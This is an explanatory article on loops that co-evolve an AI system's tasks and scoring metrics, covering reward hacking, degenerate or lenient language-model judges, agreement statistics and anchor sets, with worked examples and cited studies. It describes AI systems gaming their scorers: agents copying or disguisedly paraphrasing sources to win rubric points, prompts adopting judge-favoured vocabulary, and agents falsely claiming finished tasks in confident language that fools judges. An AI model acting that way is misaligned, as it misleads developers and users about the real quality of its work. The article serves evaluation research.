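# Degenerate metrics and reward hacking when tasks and their evaluation evolve together

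## What is a loop that evolves its own tasks and metrics?

A co-evolved loop improves an AI system while also changing how the system is scored. Ordinary methods keep the scoring fixed. A developer writes the tasks and the scoring procedure, runs the system, changes it, and keeps the change if the score rises. In a co-evolved loop, a language model typically rewrites the scoring procedure between rounds, and in some designs it also writes the tasks. Such a loop can keep improving a system at work that nobody has a good test for. However, scores can also rise without the work improving, or the scoring procedure can stop distinguishing good work from bad.

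### The parts of the loop

The loop has four parts. A task generator writes or selects the tasks, often together with answer keys or tests. A solver (a model or an agent) attempts them. A metric scores the solver's outputs. A selection rule then determines which output to return and which version of the solver to keep for the next round. If the metric can change, the rule also determines which version of the metric to keep.

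"Metric" here means any scorer, from a program that runs tests to a language model acting as judge. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models in reinforcement learning do the same job as ordinary evaluation metrics, although the two research fields seldom cite each other. For open-ended work, the metric is often a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. A judge, usually another language model, checks an output against each criterion. The score is commonly the total weight of the criteria the output meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights penalise bad behaviour.

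The solver can change in two ways. Training alters the model's weights. Alternatively, the loop leaves the weights alone and edits the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, built a harness-editing loop called RuHarness, and one round of it runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks.
2. The model summarises the failed runs and turns recurring failures into new criteria.
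3. A judge that cannot see whether a run succeeded marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The loop discards criteria that do not help to tell failed runs from successful ones, and ranks the rest.
4. Guided by the ten highest-ranked criteria, the model proposes up to three edits to the harness.
5. The loop tries the edited harnesses on separate validation tasks and adopts the best one only if it beats the current harness by more than a set margin.

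In RuHarness, the rubric guides the edits, but the benchmark's own scorer determines which are kept, so a bad rubric mostly wastes proposals. Other loops use the evolving rubric's scores directly as the reward, so a bad rubric trains the solver towards the wrong thing.

RuHarness draws on a fixed pool of tasks, whereas *GrowLoop* (2026), a system for evaluating conversations, updates both its tasks and its rubric. Refining a rubric on a fixed set of cases misses any pattern of interaction that those cases lack. Writing new cases from the rubric doesn't solve this by itself, because they can test only what the rubric already names. The system therefore looks for parts of the rubric that are new, that too few cases cover, or on which the strongest model already scores at the top. It generates cases aimed at those parts and uses the results to revise the rubric.

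### Two rounds of a report-writing loop

Suppose an agent writes short research reports, and the first task is to say whether a certain diet lowers blood pressure. The rubric has three criteria of equal weight: the report answers the question early, it discusses trial evidence, and its citations support its sentences. The judge can give half marks. The agent writes three reports. Report A is the agent's own analysis with one loose citation, report B copies passages from web pages word for word, and report C is thin.

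| Report | Answers early | Trial evidence | Citations support text | Score, first rubric | Score, revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own analysis | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| B: copied passages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C: thin | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Copied text fits its citation perfectly, so report B wins, and the selection rule moves the solver towards copying. A second process now compares the three reports and revises the rubric. It drops "answers early", which can't rank the reports because all three satisfy it, and adds a one-point penalty for verbatim copying. The last column shows the new scores. The reports are unchanged, but every score has changed and A now beats B. A change in the scores of unchanged outputs that comes from a change in the metric is called metric drift. Here the drift comes from fixing the rubric, but a rubric that had got worse could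 lower the scores by the same amount, and the scores alone would not show whether the rubric had improved.

In round two the task generator sets a harder question, on which the published trials disagree. One new report copies its sources again and scores 0.50. Another copies them but changes enough words to escape the judge's detection, and scores 1.00. A third weighs the conflicting trials in its own words, with accurate citations, and also scores 1.00. The rubric now penalizes obvious copying but not disguised copying. Unless another revision gives the last two reports different scores, the selection rule has no basis for choosing the better one.

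The copying problem comes from a real system, described in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a research agent with eight billion parameters. At each training step, a language model added scoring criteria, including some that penalized tricks such as verbatim copying. Any added criterion on which all the sampled reports scored alike was removed. The method is more conservative than the example, because the training questions stay fixed and an initial set of criteria, written from web searches, applies throughout. Training without the evolving criteria lowered average benchmark performance by at most two points, though the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not necessarily lead to a higher score on outside benchmarks.

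### Why developers let the metric change

One reason is that many tasks have no reliable metric. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a medical answer is helpful. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents that revise their own skills still depend on a reliable metric. Sometimes a benchmark exists for judging work but not for producing it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of papers and proofs, where there are benchmarks for reviewing or grading them but not for writing them.

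The other reason is that a fixed metric wears out. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, describe trouble at both ends of training. Early on, a demanding rubric gives nearly every output a low score. Later, most outputs satisfy it and nearly all scores are high. Either way the scores bunch together, and the effect on learning is easy to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method. GRPO samples several outputs for one prompt and computes for each output

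advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ (the group's standard deviation + a small constant).

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all outputs for a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that prompt. A loop that edits prompts has a similar problem, because equal scores give its selection rule no basis for choosing between candidates. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) says that "the efficacy of the test becomes a ceiling the agent cannot climb past."

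Bunched scores do not always call for a new rubric, however. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. If the outputs in a group are similar in wording and meaning, the solver is producing too little variety, and the method skips the group. If the outputs differ but get the same score, the method counts the rubric as having failed and saves the group for training the rubric writer. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but outputs can differ without differing in quality. Five correct answers in five different styles deserve equal scores, yet the method would still count the rubric as having failed.

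### Three kinds of adaptation

A score can shape a system even if the metric never changes, and sometimes even if the solver never changes either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three processes that differ in what carries over from one round to the next.

In selection under a fixed metric, the solver produces several outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. This can exploit the metric's mistakes, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an output that the metric overrates. But the solver doesn't learn from the selection, so it starts the next task unchanged. Selection also shifts the distribution of returned outputs by only a limited amount. When the system picks the best of n samples, the KL divergence from the original distribution, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most log n − (n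 − 1)/n. For six samples, that is just under 1.

When a solver repeatedly adapts to a fixed metric, its weights, prompts or stored memory accumulate both improvements and ways of exploiting the metric. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary the judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. A phrase in a shared prompt affects every later answer, not just one.

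When the loop also changes its metric, the criteria, judge prompts and past verdicts persist across rounds along with the solver's habits, and the solver and evaluator adapt to each other. Only then can the metric drift, which makes scores from different rounds incomparable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the survey whose idea of co-adaptation Wahi builds on, warns as part of a hypothesis that solver and evaluator often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This need not hold in every loop.

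*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on the same tasks. The agent worked on office workflows (AutomationBench, 600 tasks) and on banking conversations governed by a written policy (τ³ Banking, 97 tasks). The model's weights stayed frozen. Each method had six attempts at each task, except the baseline, which had one. The evaluator could inspect the results with tools, for instance by reading the cells of a spreadsheet. The table gives average pass rates over three runs.

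| Set-up | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best of six, fixed evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Solver adapts, evaluator fixed | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Solver and evaluator both adapt | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Most of the improvement comes before the evaluator changes. Letting it change adds 1.6 and 2.4 points, and the standard deviation between runs is about 2 points, so the benefit is plausible but small. The evaluator also has little time to go wrong, because each task allows only three rounds before the solver and evaluator return to their starting versions. It is more likely to go wrong in a loop that carries its metric through hundreds of training steps.

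### Reward hacking and degenerate metrics

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in ways that leave the intended quality unchanged or worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, the true one and a proxy that stands in for it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return J is the total reward it can expect. The pair of reward functions is hackable if some two policies π and π′ satisfy

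J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement under the proxy but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

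That harmless case depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every randomised policy is available, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Nearly every useful metric is therefore hackable in principle, though a given solver may not find the bad move. The definition requires true quality to fall, so the vocabulary trick in Wahi's example, which left precision unchanged, counts as reward hacking only in the broader sense.

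Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it achieves a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is close to the everyday notion of a metric that can be gamed, since the proxy tracks quality on ordinary outputs but fails on those that optimisation produces.

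A degenerate metric fails in a different way, because its verdict hardly depends on the quality of the output. One form passes nearly everything, so its false pass rate (the share of bad outputs that it passes) is close to one. The other form rejects nearly everything, so its specificity (the share of bad outputs that it rejects) is close to one, but it rejects good outputs too. Ding and colleagues describe scores that bunch low at the start of training and high at the end, which shows how a single fixed rubric can approach the second form and then the first.

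In the extreme case, a degenerate metric is a constant. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward because no output can raise it, but it also gives the solver no direction. A degenerate metric lets bad changes through as easily as good ones, or blocks both, while a gameable metric pushes the solver in a direction that is partly wrong. A gameable metric can also become degenerate. If a judge rewards a certain phrase and the solver learns to put it in every output, the phrase no longer distinguishes one output from another.

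### Anchor sets

Detecting either failure requires evidence that the loop cannot change. This is usually an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels, such as human grades or the results of reliable tests. Developers can use the anchor set to train a metric, to choose between versions of a metric, or to check each new version. A held-out anchor is stricter because its labels are used only to audit the metric, not to train or select it. Zhang and colleagues use both, with an anchor set of just ten items.

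Some reference points are not anchor sets in this sense. Ding and colleagues reward their rubric writer partly for staying close in meaning to a rubric prepared in advance. This constrains what the criteria are about, but it supplies no outputs with known verdicts, so a judge that applies good criteria too generously could go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues use no labels. When their loop proposes a new evaluator, a fixed reviewer compares its findings with those of the current evaluator on the same outputs twice, in reversed order the second time. The new evaluator replaces the current one only if it wins both comparisons. This guards against a reviewer that favours whichever report comes first, but not against a mistake shared by the reviewer and both evaluators.

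## How can a metric that passes nearly everything look sound on held-out data?

A metric that passes every output is right about every good one. If 90% of the held-out outputs are good, it agrees with the trusted labels 90% of the time, and a developer who looks only at that figure will think it works. A better statistic easily reveals the problem, but even that can look fine if the held-out data come from the loop itself.

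### Measuring agreement

Comparing a metric's verdicts with trusted labels gives four counts:

| | Metric passes it | Metric rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Bad output | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Suppose a held-out set contains 100 outputs, of which 90 are good. A constant metric passes all 100. A working metric passes 80 of the 90 good outputs and rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones. The usual measures rate them as follows:

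| Measure | Formula | Constant metric | Working metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all outputs | 90% | 88% |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 100% | 89% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2 | 50% | 84% |
| Youden's index | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0 | 0.51 |

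Chance agreement is how often the metric and the labels would agree if each kept its actual pass rate but the two were independent. It equals the share of good outputs times the share the metric passes, plus the share of bad outputs times the share it rejects. For the constant metric that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as its accuracy, so kappa is zero. For the working metric it is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.756) ÷ (1 − 0.756), or about 0.51.

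The constant metric is useless, but it scores higher than the working metric on both accuracy and F1. Its accuracy is higher because it makes ten mistakes, the working metric makes twelve, and accuracy weights all mistakes equally. F1 leaves out true negatives, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a fatal flaw when both kinds of error matter. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If bad outputs are the positive class instead of good ones, the constant metric's F1 drops from 0.95 to 0, while the working metric's is 0.57.

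The working metric in this example is fairly good, and a weaker one would score even further below the constant metric. The AGI Company's *The judge* describes a judge that correctly classifies 75% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones. On a set that is 90% good, its accuracy is 75%, 15 points below the constant metric's.

Something similar happens with real judges. WebVoyager, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, has its own judge, built on GPT-4o. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared this judge with their own newer verifier, whose verdicts they took as the reference. On runs by an agent built on GPT-5, the WebVoyager judge passed 68% of the runs that the newer verifier rejected. Its F1 was still 0.90, but its kappa was only 0.36. On runs by a weaker agent, Fara-7B, it passed a smaller share of the rejected runs, 56%, yet its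 F1 was lower, at 0.75. The main difference was that 79% of the GPT-5 agent's runs were good, compared with 49% of Fara-7B's.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as Youden's index. They simulated 100,000 cases in which a developer chooses one of three judges to rank five models. Selecting by balanced accuracy gave the best judge in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew the judges' error rates at random from the full range from zero to one, so the gaps between the metrics could be different for the judges developers choose between in practice.

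For a self-improving loop, it is worth reporting specificity separately as well. Balanced accuracy of 75% can mean that a metric passes half of the bad outputs or that it rejects half of the good ones. Passing bad outputs rewards the solver for bad work, while rejecting good ones mostly slows it down. (With only ten bad outputs in the set, one verdict moves specificity by ten points, so the estimate is rough.)

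### When half the outputs are bad

Suppose the tasks get harder, or the solver gets worse, until half of the solver's outputs are bad. Assume for now that each metric keeps its sensitivity and specificity. Of 100 new outputs, the working metric passes about 44 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones.

| | Constant, 90% good | Constant, 50% good | Working, 90% good | Working, 50% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
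| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 88% | 84% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Reported pass rate | 100% | 100% | 82% | 54% |

The share of good outputs has fallen by 40 points, but the loop's pass rate is still 100%. Measuring accuracy would now expose the constant metric, but only if somebody labels the new outputs, because its accuracy on the old held-out set is still 90%.

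*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation:

reported pass rate = share good × sensitivity + share bad × (1 − specificity)

Collot and colleagues show that the change in the reported pass rate equals the change in true quality multiplied by Youden's index. The working metric has an index of 0.69, so a true drop of 40 points appears as a drop of about 28. The constant metric has an index of zero, so its reported pass rate stays the same however much true quality changes.

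The same relation can make a judge err in opposite directions at different times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. This judge overstates the share of good outputs when the true share is below 75%, and understates it when the true share is higher. A developer who used this judge throughout a loop would overrate the solver early on and underrate it later, and so would measure less improvement than there was.

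Kappa also depends on the share of good outputs, so it is risky to compare kappas from sets where that share differs. In the table, the working metric's kappa rises from 0.51 to 0.69 although the metric has not changed. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge matched the human labels on 43 of 45 responses for one criterion, yet kappa was only 0.646 because nearly all the labels were the same. A kappa near zero alongside high accuracy is a good reason to look at the four counts, but it doesn't prove that the metric is useless.

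### How often do judges pass bad outputs?

Language-model judges often have low specificity. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by students, and then to judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias.

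Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could accept most of the invalid feedback and still have high accuracy. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would have an accuracy of about 91%, slightly less than the 92.5% of a judge that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, rejecting 53.5% of invalid feedback, but also the lowest sensitivity, accepting 83.8% of valid feedback. Majority voting didn't help, as its specificity was 19.2%. Rejecting feedback whenever four of the 14 judges objected raised specificity to 30.9%, but all 14 judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid items.

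Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers a single task. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found the same pattern with newer judges on a different task. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which one sentence of each pair is labeled acceptable. About 20 people judged each of 348 pairs, and 19 labels were doubtful because at most half of the people agreed with them. Tang and Qu asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single person caught 47%.

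The English figures are imprecise because they rest on only 19 doubtful labels. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, of which 112 had doubtful labels, the models came much closer to a single person. They caught 38% to 46% of the doubtful labels, while a single person caught 50%. The wording of the request also affects the results. When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% of the doubtful English labels but raised more false alarms.

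A large gap in pass rates can also reveal low specificity. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Seven language models then graded the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, and the experts passed 67.7%. If both figures cover the same proofs, Llama passed at least 22.5% of all proofs that the experts failed. Since the experts failed only 32.3%, Llama's false pass rate was at least about 70%, and its specificity was at most about 30%. Other judges were less lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 inflated the average score by up to 0.18, compared with up to 0.36 for Llama.

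Judges of web-browsing agents vary more. Rosset and colleagues compared WebVoyager's judge, a second judge called WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier with human labels on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. Their own annotators labeled one set of 140 runs, and an outside firm labeled another set of 106.

| Judge | Bad runs passed, own set | Good runs rejected, own set | Bad runs passed, outside set | Good runs rejected, outside set |
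|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With a stronger model, both older judges were less lenient but also rejected more good runs. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before it sees the run, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. This seems to help a lot, although it still rejected almost a third of the good runs. Its designer used the 140 runs during development, so its 92% specificity on the outside set is the better guide.

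The human labels in this study may also be somewhat lenient. After the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some annotators had probably missed a failure, but some may have deferred to the verifier.

Not every judge is lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, people considered 28% of the answers incorrect, and the judge passed only about 3% of those (0.9% of all answers), a specificity of about 97%. It also rejected 15% of the correct answers, sometimes because they were true but lacked detail. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. With one of the prompts, Fanar's ratio was about fourteen to one. ChatGPT wrongly flagged acceptable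 responses more often than it missed violations. A developer therefore can't assume a specificity just because the judge is a language model, and has to measure it for the task at hand.

Judges are lenient partly because they treat confident language as evidence of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have finished a task when the database showed they had not. Five models judged the runs under several prompts. The study measured each judge by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false success a more failure-like score than a real success. Chance is 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.83.

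The judges were worse than chance at telling false successes from failures that the agent admitted, because they rated the confident failures as more complete. Removing the agent's closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64, so the message explains only part of the problem. Advani selected failures that came with a confident claim, so judges would presumably do better on bad outputs in general. But a loop that rewards a judge's approval gives the solver an incentive to produce confident failures.

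### Held-out data that shares the loop's blind spots

Reporting specificity helps only if the held-out set contains the kinds of bad output that the metric misses, labeled as bad. When tasks and their evaluation evolve together, the process can easily produce a held-out set without such examples.

A metric that passes nearly everything can look sound on held-out tasks when they come from the same generator as the training tasks. A random split then supplies new tasks but no new kinds of task. If the generator in the report-writing example never produces a question on which published trials disagree, the held-out tasks won't include one either, and an audit can't show how the rubric handles reports on such questions. A random split alone would have made Advani's classifier, which is itself a metric, look much more reliable than it was. Its AUROC was 0.94 when training and test runs were split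 at random, but 0.83 when the two sets had no tasks in common. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged 0.67.

The judge used as the metric can also produce the held-out labels, in which case agreement between the two measures only consistency. A metric that passes everything agrees perfectly with labels it produced itself, and its specificity can't be computed because no output has a bad label. Labels from the solver's own model family carry a similar risk. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested a proof grader built on OpenAI's o3 against expert scores and found errors on 28.9% of o3's own proofs, a higher rate than for any other model's. Overall, the grader gave too much credit about as often as too little, so the average score would not have shown the higher error rate on o3's proofs.

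Even a judge from another developer can remove the evidence an audit needs. Tang and Qu used Gemini 3.8 Flash to filter the English and French sentence pairs, then tested ten small open models on them. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models were 18.9 points less accurate on those Gemini flagged as faulty than on those it accepted. Removing every pair Gemini flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. Gemini had discarded many valid items that language models tend to get wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges from different developers make the same errors far more often than chance would predict.

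Finally, the held-out outputs may come from an earlier solver. In the report-writing example, the judge could detect verbatim copying but not disguised copying. It might reject every copied report in an anchor set built from first-round reports, for a specificity of 100%, but it would still pass the disguised copies in round two. Its specificity would therefore fall as the solver changed, whereas the calculation for half-bad outputs assumed that specificity stays constant. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote agents' admissions of failure in a confident style, leaving the failed runs otherwise unchanged, and the verdicts of both judges and classifiers changed in about 20% to 25% of cases.

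### Does the skill transfer, or is the metric right?

"Held-out" can refer to two different tests, and passing one is little evidence of passing the other. A developer can run a skill on tasks that the loop did not use, to see whether the improvement transfers. A developer can also compare the metric's verdicts with trusted labels that the loop did not use, to see whether the metric is right.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, carried out the transfer test. A skill here is a set of instructions or code that an agent loads before it starts work. Piao and colleagues compared five methods that repeatedly rewrite a skill, and one that writes it once, on six benchmarks. All used the same model, the same agent and the same split of tasks, and the test tasks stayed locked until each method had chosen its final skill. For each skill they calculated

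retention = gain on test tasks − gain on training tasks,

where each gain is measured in percentage points against the agent with no skill. Subtracting the no-skill score matters because the test tasks may simply be harder. On SpreadsheetBench, which asks agents to edit spreadsheets, the agent with no skill solved 42.5% of the training tasks and 27.5% of the test tasks. With a skill from a method called EvoSkill it solved 60% and 30%. The gains are 17.5 and 2.5 points, so retention is −15.

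Of the 36 combinations of method and benchmark, 21 showed a gain in training. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Retention for these 21 skills ranged from −15 to +3.4 points. Each benchmark has only 17 to 40 test tasks, so one task moves a test score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. EvoSkill's test gain on SpreadsheetBench amounts to one task. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than any one result. The skills also suggest why some gains didn't carry over to the test tasks. One skill included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one, and an edit changed this to always creating one. With that edit, the training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

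Most of these benchmarks score outputs with executable checks, such as inspecting the edited workbook or running a repository's tests, though HealthBench uses rubrics written by physicians. The skills could not change the checks, so a lower gain on the test tasks points to a problem with the skill. Executable checks can be wrong, but they are often more reliable than a language-model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the state of the application matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge with the same checklist matched them on 95.

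Piao and colleagues also tested a metric, using a language model as a judge to score skills from their text alone. In 108 of 126 pairs of finished skills, the skill with the higher judge score also did better on the test tasks. The judge was much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit. Its predictions correlated with the actual change in test score at 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical programming tasks. A loop usually has to decide on single edits, so the high agreement on finished skills would be a poor reason to let this judge make those decisions.

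The transfer test can't detect a degenerate metric, and may even make one look good. Suppose a developer scores the agent without a skill, using SpreadsheetBench's own checks, and the loop then replaces those checks with a metric that passes everything. The final skill scores 100% on both the training and the test tasks. It appears to gain 57.5 points on the training tasks and 72.5 on the test tasks, a retention of +15, even if the skill does nothing.

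## Why do metrics trained inside the loop become lenient?

A loop can produce a metric that passes everything without anyone writing one, because it trains or selects its metric for some measurable property, and a metric that passes everything may score very well on that property. Language-model judges are often lenient to begin with, so a loop can end up with a lenient metric just by failing to correct them. Some loops also reward leniency. The systems below reward their metrics for agreeing with the solver, for repeating their own majority verdict, for making the solver's reports more alike, or for raising the solver's score. A metric can do well on any of these without rejecting any bad outputs.

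### Agreement with the solver

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to solve science questions and to check the solutions. For each question, the model writes several solutions and several verification strategies. A strategy is an instruction for testing a solution, such as checking it against physical constraints or working backwards from the answer. A separate, fixed model applies every strategy to every solution and returns pass or fail.

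Without an answer key, the simplest reward for a strategy is how often solutions pass it. He and colleagues write this naive objective as

J = E[1(solution s passes strategy v)],

which is the expected pass rate over the solver's solutions and the verifier's strategies. It is the reported pass rate from the previous section, now used as a reward.

A verifier that accepts every solution scores 1.0, while a perfectly accurate one scores p, the share of solutions that are correct. If 60% are correct, the accurate verifier scores 0.6, and training pushes it towards accepting the incorrect 40%. Higher specificity always lowers J unless every solution is correct. The gain from accepting everything is 1 − p, so the pull towards leniency is strongest on the questions that the solver gets wrong most often, where the solver most needs an accurate metric.

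The solver then stops learning because its reward for a solution, the share of strategies that the solution passes, is now always 1.

Sci-CoE uses a stricter reward. In the first stage, which has about 4,000 labelled questions, a strategy's reward is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects, made negative if it also rejects any correct solution. A strategy that accepts everything therefore earns 0, and one that judges every solution correctly earns 1. The second stage has no labels, so the loop treats a solution as correct if it passes at least 80% of the strategies.

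That substitution can bring the leniency back, because the second stage amplifies whatever standard most strategies share when it begins. Suppose there are ten solutions, six of them correct, and ten strategies. Nine strategies reject only one obviously wrong solution, and the tenth accurately rejects all four wrong ones. The other three wrong solutions each pass nine of the ten strategies, so the loop treats them as correct. The nine lenient strategies pass every solution that counts as correct and reject the one that doesn't, so each earns 1. The accurate strategy rejects three solutions that count as correct, so it earns −1. If nine of the ten strategies had been accurate instead, the same rule would have rewarded accuracy.

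He and colleagues try to keep the strategies from converging by adding what they call a geometric reward:

reward = consensus term + 0.5 × reliability + 0.5 × diversity.

The consensus term is the signed share just described. The other two terms, reliability and diversity, use an embedding model that turns the text of each strategy into a vector. Reliability is higher the closer a strategy's vector is to the average of all the vectors, which discourages irrelevant strategies. For diversity, the method projects the vectors onto a plane and rewards strategies that lie in different directions from the average. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on three science benchmarks.

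| Training | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 63.2% | 31.8% |
| Consensus term only, no labelled stage | 58.1% | 63.0% | 31.6% |
| Labelled stage, then consensus term only | 63.1% | 63.3% | 32.1% |
| Labelled stage, then geometric reward | 64.1% | 63.5% | 32.5% |

Without the labelled stage, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all three benchmarks, which fits the idea that consensus amplifies the starting standard. With the labelled stage but only the consensus term, the strategies formed a few groups of near-duplicates, many of them as simple as a format check. The geometric reward spread them out, but the benefit was small, amounting to two of the 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond. With 30,000 unlabelled questions instead of 18,000, the full method reached 65.7%. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B, dropped from 81.3% to 79.3% after training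 on the smaller set.

The reliability and diversity terms depend only on the wording of the strategies. Five lenient checks on five different subjects could score high on diversity, so these terms counter leniency only indirectly, by making it more likely that some strategy catches a given mistake. In one case from He and colleagues, a solution gave six plates for a separation column that needs seven. A broad check of the solution's steps passed it, but a stage-by-stage calculation rejected it.

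They also give the variance of the average of M verdicts, each with error rate ε, when the errors have a correlation of ρ:

variance = ε(1 − ε) ÷ M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ].

With an error rate of 20%, a single verdict has a variance of 0.16. Averaging ten verdicts reduces it to 0.016 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.088 if their correlation is 0.5. Varied strategies should therefore give a steadier reward. But the reward can still be lenient, because averaging doesn't remove leniency that the verdicts share.

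Accuracy also depends on the fixed outside judge, a model with 235 billion parameters. When Qwen3-8B applied its own strategies instead, its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 59.6%, below that of the untrained model. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when the large judge assessed solutions without any strategies.

### The metric's own majority vote

A loop can also reward a verifier for agreeing with itself. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in three roles. A questioner writes questions and reference answers from long documents, a responder answers the questions, and a verifier decides whether each response means the same as the reference answer. The verifier judges every response eight times. The majority verdict helps determine the responder's reward, and each judgment earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise.

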